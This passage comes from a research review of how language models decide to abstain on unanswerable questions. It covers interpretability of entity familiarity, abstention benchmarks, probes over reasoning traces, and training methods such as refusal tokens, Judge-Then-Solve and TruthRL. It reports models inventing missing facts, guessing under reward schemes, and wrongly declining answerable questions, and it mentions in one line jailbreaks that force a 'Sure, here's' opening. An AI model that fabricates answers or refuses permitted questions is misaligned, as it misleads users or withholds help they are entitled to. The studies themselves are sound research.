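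Part of the gain comes from calibration, because the researchers tuned the network's threshold and left the margin's at zero. But the network also ranked questions better, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86. A logistic regression on the same contributions achieved most of the improvement.

The network, which uses only the state before the first token, slightly outperformed HaMI, a detector that uses hidden states from the written reply and got 79.2% right. This supports deciding early when a question is unanswerable, because the fault is already in the prompt and writing a reply adds little evidence about it. Semantic entropy over ten sampled replies had an AUROC of only 0.53.

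The gain was much larger on KUQ (22 points) than on the two benchmarks with passages (7 to 8 points). Questions about the future and unsolved problems have distinctive wording, so the network may have learned to recognize types of question. But without retraining, it also beat the sign of the margin on two other benchmarks, HotpotQA and SelfAware, for every model, by 6.9 points on average. For models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, the researchers had to locate the circuit and train the network again, and the gain was 6.3 points.

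None of these tests covers wrong answers to answerable questions, as the paper acknowledges. A network that predicts answerability should let the model answer the coke question whether or not the model has learned the figure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied missing knowledge directly by asking Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then analyzed the models' hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from many thousands.

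Some latents were active almost only at the end of known names, and others almost only at the end of unknown ones. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The latents that separated the names best were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues tested what these latents do by steering, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state while the model runs. Adding the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. The unknown-name direction also weakened the attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name, so it may interfere with recall as well as encourage abstention.

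In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of an upcoming error at a token just before the reply, using only questions that the older Gemma 2B had tried to answer. A single latent distinguished errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The same latent was active in ordinary text about information that was undisclosed or undecided, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The chat model therefore answered even though its activations before the first token contained some evidence that it lacked the answer.

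Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that the model declines to answer by default. Features that promote "can't answer" replies seem to be active on any question in chat format, and "known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. When asked which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, Haiku declined to answer, but it named a seemingly random sport when experimenters activated the "known answer" features. The same mechanism may explain some errors that occur without intervention. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote.

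### Steering compared with normal operation

Steering shows what a signal can do at a strength the experimenter chooses, which may be far above any that occurs naturally. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state itself. The experiments on Haiku also needed much stronger activations than the original prompts produced. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan.

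Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, retested the two main latents in Gemma 2 2B at natural strengths. They paired questions about known names with matching questions about unknown ones. In the installation test, they gave the latent in the known-name question the value it had in the unknown-name question, then measured how far the model's behavior moved:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in abstention after installing the value}}{\text{natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question}}$$

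Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known names and 70% of questions about unknown ones. If installing the latent's unknown-name value in the known-name questions raises abstention from 10% to 16%, the latent accounts for only 6 of the 60 percentage points between them, a result of 0.1. The removal test does the reverse and puts the known-name value into the unknown-name questions.

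Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect, but at natural values the latents transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. The test was probably sensitive enough, because a direction for refusing instructions did show an effect at natural values. They also tested a broader direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction had a strong effect but removing it had a weak one, possibly because other signals carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had the stronger effect, which suggests that the direction contributes to abstention but can't produce it alone.

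Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used steering to compare three reasons for declining to answer: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. They built pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant detail. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity. For missing knowledge, they replaced real names with fictional ones.

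In Qwen3-4B, adding any of the three directions in the middle layers increased abstention, and subtracting it reduced abstention. A direction derived from one reason for abstaining also affected abstention for the other reasons, so the three directions share a component. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a reasoning trace. The shared component may represent declining in general, in which case a system that reads it could confuse questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer with harmful ones. These tests used steering, and Itai and colleagues did not check whether the shared component's strength without steering drives the decision.

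### Why evidence for abstaining may arrive late

The late swing toward abstention in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* may originate in earlier layers, because each contribution $v_k$ measures only a component's direct effect on the output. If a middle layer detects that a name is unfamiliar and a late layer acts on that signal, the whole effect counts toward the late layer's contribution.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) found a delay of this kind in ordinary recall. Four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters completed prompts such as "The capital of France is". Agarwal replaced hidden states with those from a matching prompt about Japan and checked whether the answer changed to Tokyo. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at the country's name changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the state at the last token did so in about 2%. In the late layers,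 the pattern reversed. The information about the country was present at its name from the start but didn't reach the last token, where the model predicts the next word, until the late layers.

If information about whether a name is familiar takes the same route, abstention would appear late even if the model detected early that the name was unfamiliar. This remains a hypothesis, because Agarwal tested only short fill-in prompts and didn't study abstention. If it is correct, a monitor that reads only the last token's middle layers could miss evidence already available at the name.

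A model may also decide to answer before it has chosen the answer. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for early commitment in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, as they completed rhyming verses. Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and activated those for another word. Doing this at most positions in one Gemma prompt left the new word's probability at about 0.000005%, but doing it at the last token before the rhyme raised the probability to 46%.

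Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to choose some rhymes at the line break, before writing the line. Jacopin originally presented the result in small models as a replication of that finding, but a July 2026 correction reports that intervening at the line break has no effect in those models. They therefore showed no sign of choosing the word until they were about to write it.

### Evidence that could decide between the accounts

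The clearest test of whether a model declines or answers by default would be to remove the signal of familiarity from a question about a well-known person. A model that declines by default should then abstain, even though nothing has marked the name as unknown, while one that answers by default should keep answering, perhaps wrongly, until something does. The experimenters would have to use values that occur naturally, as Che and Li did, and measure the margin at each layer.

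Existing results differ on whether models decline by default. When experimenters suppressed the "known answer" features on the question about Michael Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified", as it should if declining is the default. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the unknown-name direction from the weights made the model answer more, which suggests that abstention depends partly on an active signal of ignorance. The default could differ between models because it depends on training. In Haiku, it seems to depend on the chat format, without which the model guessed that Michael Batkin plays pickleball.

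The experiments also used different kinds of question. A MuSiQue question with a missing document can contain many familiar names, yet the models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* leaned toward abstaining on 90% of these questions. Recognizing names can't explain that result, so these models must have another way to detect missing evidence. A fair comparison would test the same model on unfamiliar names, familiar names with obscure facts, and passages that lack the answer. The obscure facts matter most for abstention, because a familiar name could switch off the model's default of abstaining when it should abstain.

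## Abstention during long reasoning

Most of the experiments on first tokens and hidden states used replies of a few words. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its reply, so a signal for abstaining has much longer to fade or grow. If abstention does get worse, the evidence points mainly to the model failing to act on information it still has, though the information could also be lost or no longer show up in the readout.

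### Reasoning training and abstention in 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg/kg. The researchers made math and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, using a broad definition of abstention that includes caveats and partial answers, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample.

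Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average. Kirichenko and colleagues based this widely cited figure on only two pairs of models, comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also worsened in math and science, even though reasoning training made the models' answers to solvable problems more accurate.

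The researchers also varied the length of reasoning by cutting off s1.1's trace after 512 to 4,096 tokens and forcing a final answer. Accuracy rose with more tokens, but abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable math problems and fell on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

When the judge could read the traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty. Often a trace expressed doubt but the final answer was definite. However, some of these expressions were probably habitual, since the developers of s1.1 had trained it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Counting doubt in the trace as abstention also wrongly flagged more answerable questions.

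### Results on newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The drop in abstention reported in *AbstentionBench* therefore extends beyond the two model pairs compared there.

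Tests that vary the amount of reasoning within one model give mixed results. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) showed models a photograph and an instruction that a robot should not carry out, such as fetching an object that isn't there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on 4.3% of 162 unanswerable medical questions without reasoning and 8.6% with it. The difference is about seven questions and could be due to chance.

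The clearest gain from reasoning appears in *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026), which gave each model a set of problems and a token budget and asked it to plan which problems to attempt before solving any. Across ten models that could run with or without extended reasoning, reasoning raised the average share of unanswerable problems left out of the plan from 26% to 47%. A score that also penalizes leaving out answerable problems improved in all ten, so the models weren't simply skipping more problems. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) found a similar benefit for most of the vision-language models it tested at recognizing when an image didn't match the task whose progress they were estimating. But *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal gains, and its best model abstained on 43% of the questions that required it, compared with 91% for people.

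One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when it is about whether to attempt the problem, as in *TRIAGE*, and hurts when it is about the solution. Yeke and colleagues' analysis of GPT-5.4's failures fits this explanation. In the largest group (964 cases), the instruction was ambiguous, and the model picked one of the possible objects and wrote a plan for it. But the studies also differ in their models and tasks, so the explanation still needs a test that changes only what the model reasons about.

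### What a failed trace contains

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the traces of five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came from SUM, a dataset from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025). Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition problems so that they no longer had an answer. Liu and colleagues instructed the models not to make extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

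The models failed in two ways. Sometimes they invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem, and calculated an answer from it. In other cases they kept restarting their reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information. Liu and colleagues call this cognitive fixation. On the unanswerable problems in the SUM test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained correctly 17% of the time, invented an answer 28% of the time and ran out of tokens 55% of the time.

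Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces to find out whether the model would have made the right decision at some point. They stopped at each "wait" in the traces that ran out of tokens and at each paragraph break in the shorter ones that ended in an invented answer, each time asking the model to answer immediately. This produced a correct abstention at some point in more than half of the traces that ran out of tokens and in a notable share of the others.

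A model has many chances to write "I don't know" by accident in a long trace, so the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem had no answer. It often gave the correct reason. But the request told the model that the problem was unanswerable, and it may have found the fault only because of that hint.

Liu and colleagues found evidence without such hints by training linear probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. They averaged each probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily through the trace and mostly exceeded 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect probe would probably score below 100%, because Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that only 87% were properly unanswerable.

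This is strong evidence that the information persists during reasoning, but weaker evidence that the hidden states themselves become more informative. An average over more tokens is less noisy even if no single state improves, and later states may partly reflect expressions of doubt already in the reasoning text.

### Making a model act on the signal

Liu and colleagues then ran the probe during reasoning. When it indicated that the problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to answer "I don't know" rather than guess. It also ended the reasoning early. The table shows the effect of each part on R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

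| Change | Correct abstention | Invented answer | Out of tokens | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| Early exit only | 26.1% | 33.4% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| Instruction only | 43.3% | 18.3% | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Both | 60.9% | 15.7% | 23.4% | 60.9% |

With both changes, the average response to an unanswerable problem also shrank from 5,088 tokens to 2,419. The abstention rate of the stronger Qwen3-14B on these problems rose from 54% to 78%.

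Early exit alone increased the share of invented answers because it required the model to give a final answer, which it often made up. The dynamic abstention that Davidov and colleagues tested on mathematics avoids this problem because the model always abstains when it stops early. An operator who wants to shorten reasoning therefore has to specify what the model should do when it stops.

The most direct evidence of a failure to act comes from comparing the model's answers immediately before and after the inserted instruction. On SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B would have replied "I don't know" in 30% of cases before the instruction and in 78% after it. The preceding trace was the same, so the model hadn't gained information from further reasoning. But the instruction did include the probe's prediction that something was probably missing. The increase may come partly from that evidence and partly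 from lowering the confidence needed to abstain.

### How early missing information appears

Tsvilodub and colleagues had a language model mark every sentence in a reasoning trace that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace. The models then kept writing, and their traces were at least as long as those for answerable questions. People did not clearly show this pattern, as 83 participants took about the same time to respond to answerable and unanswerable questions.

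The researchers then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes whatever follows the first mention:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{correct} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the trace, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences, its reward is 0.625. If it abstained after 12 sentences, the reward would be 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the mention stayed in roughly the same place or moved earlier.

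They compared this reward with one for correctness alone and one that subtracts a penalty for every token above a minimum length. All three gave credit for justified abstention and improved it.

| Reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −0.02 |
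| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −0.09 |
| Penalty after first mention | 591 | 689 | −0.03 |

The new reward improved abstention by an average of 14.7% according to the paper's abstract and 0.175 according to its results section. But the reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, while traces stayed nearly as long as before. Shorter reasoning therefore isn't necessary for better abstention, and the credit for abstaining probably explains much of the gain. The new reward's main benefit is that it saves tokens with a smaller loss of accuracy than the plain length penalty.

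The first mention of missing information is also not always a reason to stop, because models express doubt about answerable questions too. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* deals with this by measuring how much doubt a model normally writes when a question is sound. It counts 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", and divides the count by the number of tokens so far:

$$u(\ell) = \frac{\text{number of doubt phrases in the first } \ell \text{ tokens}}{\ell}$$

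The method computes this density every 250 tokens and records the highest value in each of $n$ traces on sound questions. To stop at most a fraction $\alpha$ of sound questions, it sorts these peaks from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 traces and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest peak. The operator doesn't need examples of faulty questions, but the guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds only if new sound questions resemble those used to set the threshold. How many faulty questions the method catches depends on how explicitly the model expresses doubt in its traces.

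### Early decodability and commitment

If a probe can read an answer from an early hidden state, the model hasn't necessarily settled on that answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* defines commitment from the model's own probabilities. At each position $t$ before the verdict, it measures how strongly the model would favor "yes" over "no" if it had to answer at that point:

$$\delta_t = \log P(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log P(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

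The model commits at the first position where the favored answer matches the final one, $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2 (about 88% for one side), and the preference doesn't switch again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens between this position and the point where a reader can see the verdict.

Qwen3-4B committed to an answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before stating it. When it judged whether the sum of four numbers was even, it gave its verdict after about 43 tokens, having committed about 17 tokens earlier. When it compared two sums, it committed after about five tokens. Its accuracy on that task was 84%, and in eight of its wrong responses it had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before stating it. A stable preference therefore shows which answer the model will give, but that answer may be wrong.

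An operator can't identify when the model has committed while it is still writing, because the definition depends on whether its preference switches later. The tasks were very short and had fixed line-by-line formats, so they don't show when a model commits in a trace of several thousand tokens.

In the stopping-point test, a model may answer "I don't know" when stopped halfway through a trace, yet invent an answer when allowed to finish. It preferred to abstain at the halfway point but hadn't committed to doing so. Liu and colleagues found that failed traces would produce "I don't know" at fewer stopping points than successful ones, and with lower confidence. The preference for abstaining was therefore weaker in the failed traces, so some of the failures may reflect real uncertainty about whether the problem was faulty.

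A probe's success is even weaker evidence, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied how the open model Olmo-3-7B adds long numbers. Probes could read from its hidden states whether a digit had to be carried. Dalton then replaced parts of the hidden states to reverse the carry, which should have changed one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs of problems, the better of two replacement methods produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of cases, and the other never did. Either the model calculates the carry in some other way, or the replacements missed the right part of the network.

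The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' probes. Their intervention added text to the trace and left the probed signal itself unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the model normally uses that signal to decide.

### Why models answer anyway

Users normally expect an answer, and a prompt that doesn't mention abstention implies that one exists. Changing the prompt can greatly affect how often a model abstains. *Jev in Medicine* cites earlier results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized 3.7% of unanswerable medical questions under a plain prompt and 44–52% when the prompt warned that some had no answer. In the robot tests by Yeke and colleagues, an explicit policy on abstaining raised GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15% to 88%. Every instruction in that benchmark calls for abstention, though, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose benchmark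 includes answerable questions, found that a similar prompt increased abstention without increasing false abstention much.

But prompts that presuppose an answer can't explain the failures in Liu and colleagues' study, because their prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. Tsvilodub and colleagues also told their models to abstain if information was missing, and the reasoning versions still did worse than the chat versions.

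Another explanation is that once a model has written a page of calculations toward an answer, the most natural continuation is to give one. Dalton's experiments provide some support. When three versions of Olmo read the same reasoning about an addition problem, their accuracy was similar, whichever version had written it, so the final answer depended more on the text than on the model reading it. This explanation would also account for the tests of s1.1 and GPT-5.4, in which the same model abstained less with a larger reasoning budget.

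However, a larger budget also gives a model time to complete an invented solution that a shorter limit would have cut off. Momentum is also hard to reconcile with *TRIAGE*, in which reasoning helped models recognize unanswerable problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, inserting one paragraph changed many of the model's decisions, so any momentum from the earlier text can't be very strong.

The explanation with the best experimental support is that training rewards correct answers but never abstention, so guessing can earn a reward and abstaining can't, as on a benchmark scored by plain accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in the Tülu 3 models after successive stages of training. It improved in most categories as the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then declined when reinforcement learning rewarded verifiably correct answers.

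Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by training four models with reinforcement learning on math problems. When every training problem had an answer, the models' abstention rates fell, in the largest case by more than 80%, and all four abstained on at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the SUM test. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded abstention on those. The three larger models abstained on 73–90% of the unanswerable test problems, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters abstained on only 1%. Accuracy fell by at most five percentage points on four sets of answerable math problems, and by three to ten points on a fifth set with only 40 problems.

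Rewards can't fully explain every drop in abstention. The Tülu 3 models' abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply while they were learning from example replies. The two reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* also learned by imitating other models' reasoning traces, so any effect of rewards must have reached them through those examples.

The reward used by Shi and colleagues also gives no credit for abstaining on a sound problem that is too hard for the model, so guessing is still the best policy there. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reward abstention on any problem with a value $c$ between 0 and 1. Maximizing the average reward directly often produced models that always abstained. They therefore maximized

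$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a right answer and $p_E$ the probability of a wrong one. When a model almost always abstains, $p_S$ is close to zero and the first term becomes very negative, which pushes the model to try again.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained with $c = 0.8$ gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its share of right answers was 3.1 percentage points lower. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, although Chow's rule with $c = 0.8$ would require an answer to be at least 80% likely to be right. The objective itself allows some guessing. If a model solves a problem on a share $p$ of its attempts and can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones, the objective is highest when it attempts the problem with probability $(1-c)/(1-p)$,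 or always if $p$ is at least $c$. At $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, that probability is 40%, while under Chow's rule the model would always abstain.

In the traces published by Arora and colleagues, these models abstain after an attempt has failed. In a problem about red and blue marbles in an urn, the model derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3. It tried another approach, got the same impossible result, concluded that it had probably made a mistake, and answered "I don't know". The problem does have an answer, and the contradiction came only from the model's own calculation.

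## Training a model to decide before it answers

Arora and colleagues' models abstain only after an attempt has failed. A developer can instead train a model to decide earlier, with its first token or in a short written judgment before it starts on the problem. Such training makes models abstain more often when they should, but it can also make them decline questions they could have answered. Recent experiments on factual questions suggest that much of the training's apparent benefit comes from better answers rather than better abstention.

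### Refusal tokens

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added two special tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for refusing and one for responding. Every training response begins with the token that describes it, so the model learns to predict what kind of reply it will give before writing the first word. At run time, the system writes the refusal token if its probability is above a threshold $T$. Lowering $T$ makes the model refuse more often, without any retraining.

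In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the model generates the refusal token, followed by an explanation that H. G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, it generates the response token, followed by the claim that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. Some of these requests are incomplete, have no definite answer or need abilities the model lacks. Others are unsafe or treat the model as a person. The training data also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which are similar requests that the model should answer. The model should decline 1,000 of the 1,379 test requests.

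Adding the tokens raised the F1 score for refusals from 0.918 to 0.940 before anyone adjusted the threshold. F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that were justified with the share of requests it should have refused that it did refuse. F1 is lenient here, because a model that declined everything would score 0.84. The share of contrast requests that the model wrongly declined is more informative, and it fell from 18% to 13%.

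Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each of the five reasons for refusing. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for two of them raised correct refusals in those categories by 5 and 8 percentage points, while wrong refusals stayed at about 12%. With a single refusal token, the same threshold raised wrong refusals from 13% to 23%.

When the only refusals in the training data were for questions with a problem about dates, the model began to decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of contrast examples, which were answerable questions about dates, prevented this.

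The first token strongly influences the reply but doesn't fully determine it. After the refusal token, the model still answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often with a disclaimer first. After the response token, it declined in 46 of 323 cases. To guarantee a refusal after the refusal token, an operator has to end the reply there and show a fixed message. The token's probability is also poorly calibrated as a forecast of refusal, with an average error of 0.27, so the operator has to choose the threshold by testing.

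A more important limit for abstention is that the labels describe the kind of request, not what this model knows. A developer could instead label questions by whether the model answers them correctly, but those labels would become outdated as the model changed. The probe that Davidov and colleagues used to monitor whole solutions also did better than special abstention tokens.

Safety refusals also depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so some attacks try to make a model open with a phrase such as "Sure, here's".

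### A written judgment before the solution

A single token leaves the model no room to work out what is wrong with a question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Judge-Then-Solve, a method that has the model write a short assessment before it answers. The method is meant to close the detection-to-abstention gap, in which a model notices that information is missing but answers anyway.

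Before extra training, Qwen3-30B mentioned the missing information in its trace on 53% of flawed questions but abstained on only 21%. The researchers then trained it with plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and justified abstentions. According to the paper's text, the trained model detected 77.8% of the flaws and abstained on 63.6% of the flawed questions, so it still answered about 18% of the questions whose flaws it had detected. The results table lists detection at 69.4%, which would reduce that share to about 8%.

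Under Judge-Then-Solve, the model begins its reasoning trace by listing what the question provides, checking for anything missing, and giving a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". In one example, the question is how many slices of pizza are left after Jenny gives away a third and a quarter of the pizza and eats two slices. The model notes that the question doesn't give the total number of slices, writes "unanswerable", ends its trace, and tells the user what is missing. If the verdict is "answerable", the model solves the problem in the same trace.

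Gu and colleagues first taught the format with 1,091 examples written by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{length}}$$

The format term is 1 if the reply has the required structure, and the consistency term is 1 if the final reply matches the verdict. The task term applies only when both of these are satisfied:

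| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flawed | – | 0 | +1 |

The length term applies only to failed replies and stays between −0.1 and 0.1. It favors shorter replies when the question is flawed, to discourage long reasoning from invented premises, and longer replies when the question is sound.

Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to abstain only on flawed questions. On a sound question, abstaining scores lower than a wrong answer, so a model that lacks a needed fact, such as the heating value of coke, scores higher by guessing. The training could even make a model guess more in such cases.

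### Results and false abstentions

Gu and colleagues tested the method on problems with missing premises and on four parts of AbstentionBench, including one on medical diagnosis. "R1-Distill" in the table is DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

| Model and training | Abstains on flawed questions | Abstains once it detects the flaw | Declines sound questions | Tokens per flawed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
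| R1-Distill, no extra training | 18.6% | 41.1% | 0.0% | 2,606 |
| R1-Distill, plain reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 81.4% | 0.6% | 1,765 |
| R1-Distill, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 99.8% | 7.6% | 349 |
| Qwen3-30B, no extra training | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 2,839 |
| Qwen3-30B, plain reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 1,200 |
| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 99.3% | 5.3% | 343 |

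The gap almost disappears, but the format nearly guarantees this because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop. The remaining failures are mostly flaws the model doesn't detect. After training, Qwen3-30B still missed 27% of the flaws, the same share as before training when the researchers prompted it to check for missing information first.

The written judgment helped R1-Distill far more than Qwen3-30B. When trained without the judgment, but with the other training steps and the length reward, R1-Distill abstained on 61% of flawed questions instead of 88.5%, and Qwen3-30B abstained on 69% instead of 72%. Qwen3-30B also declined only 1.6% of sound questions without the judgment, and adding it raised that rate by nearly four percentage points. The researchers ran each training configuration only once, so the small differences for Qwen3-30B may be due to chance.

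The paper on Judge-Then-Solve describes the loss on sound questions as mild. The loss may be larger, because the paper seems to calculate accuracy only over the questions a model answered, since one variant's reported accuracy is higher than the share of questions it answered. If so, the share of all sound questions that Qwen3-30B gets right falls from about 95% under plain reinforcement learning to 88% under Judge-Then-Solve.

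Whether this is a good trade depends on how common flawed questions are. If half of 1,000 questions are flawed, Qwen3-30B gains about 44 justified abstentions and loses about 33 right answers. If only 100 are flawed, it gains about 9 and loses about 60.

Judge-Then-Solve has the model commit to a verdict before it solves the problem, but after it has started writing. In the pizza example, the model writes about 80 words before the verdict. This fits the results of *TRIAGE*, in which reasoning helped when models used it to plan which problems to attempt. Gu and colleagues did not test a version that gives the verdict first, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from writing out the check.

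### Rewarding abstention on hard questions

Other methods train models to abstain when they lack knowledge. R-Tuning, from 2024, finds the training questions a model gets wrong and teaches it to express doubt about them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version that replaces the answer with "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. Another version, also called R-Tuning, keeps the answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the model decides whether it is sure only after answering.

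TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same question and gives each an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If abstentions and errors both scored −1, all the rewards in a group containing only those two would be equal, and the model would learn nothing from it. Scoring abstentions 0 instead gives them a positive advantage in that group and a negative one in a group of mostly right answers.

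TruthRL reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers on the CRAG benchmark from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% when the model was given retrieved documents. The selective risk, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong, fell from 47% to 26%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 53% to 21% on average over four benchmarks, while right answers fell only from 32% to 31%.

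Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *UCPO* that this calculation penalizes honest doubt when right answers are common in a group. Their method compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and calculates the advantage of an abstention separately by scaling the advantage of the right answers.

### Better answers or better abstention

TruthRL changes a model's answers as well as its abstentions, so a lower error rate doesn't show that it has learned when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects by tracking what happens to each of the starting model's answers. If the starting model has an error rate of $r_0$ and the new system answers a share $c$ of the $N$ questions, the selective risk is

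$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

with

$$G_{\text{ans}} = \frac{\text{errors corrected} - \text{right answers spoiled}}{cN}, \qquad G_{\text{dis}} = \frac{\text{errors withheld}}{(1-c)N}$$

The first gain, $G_{\text{ans}}$, measures how much the system's answers improve. The second, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer, so it measures how well the system distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones.

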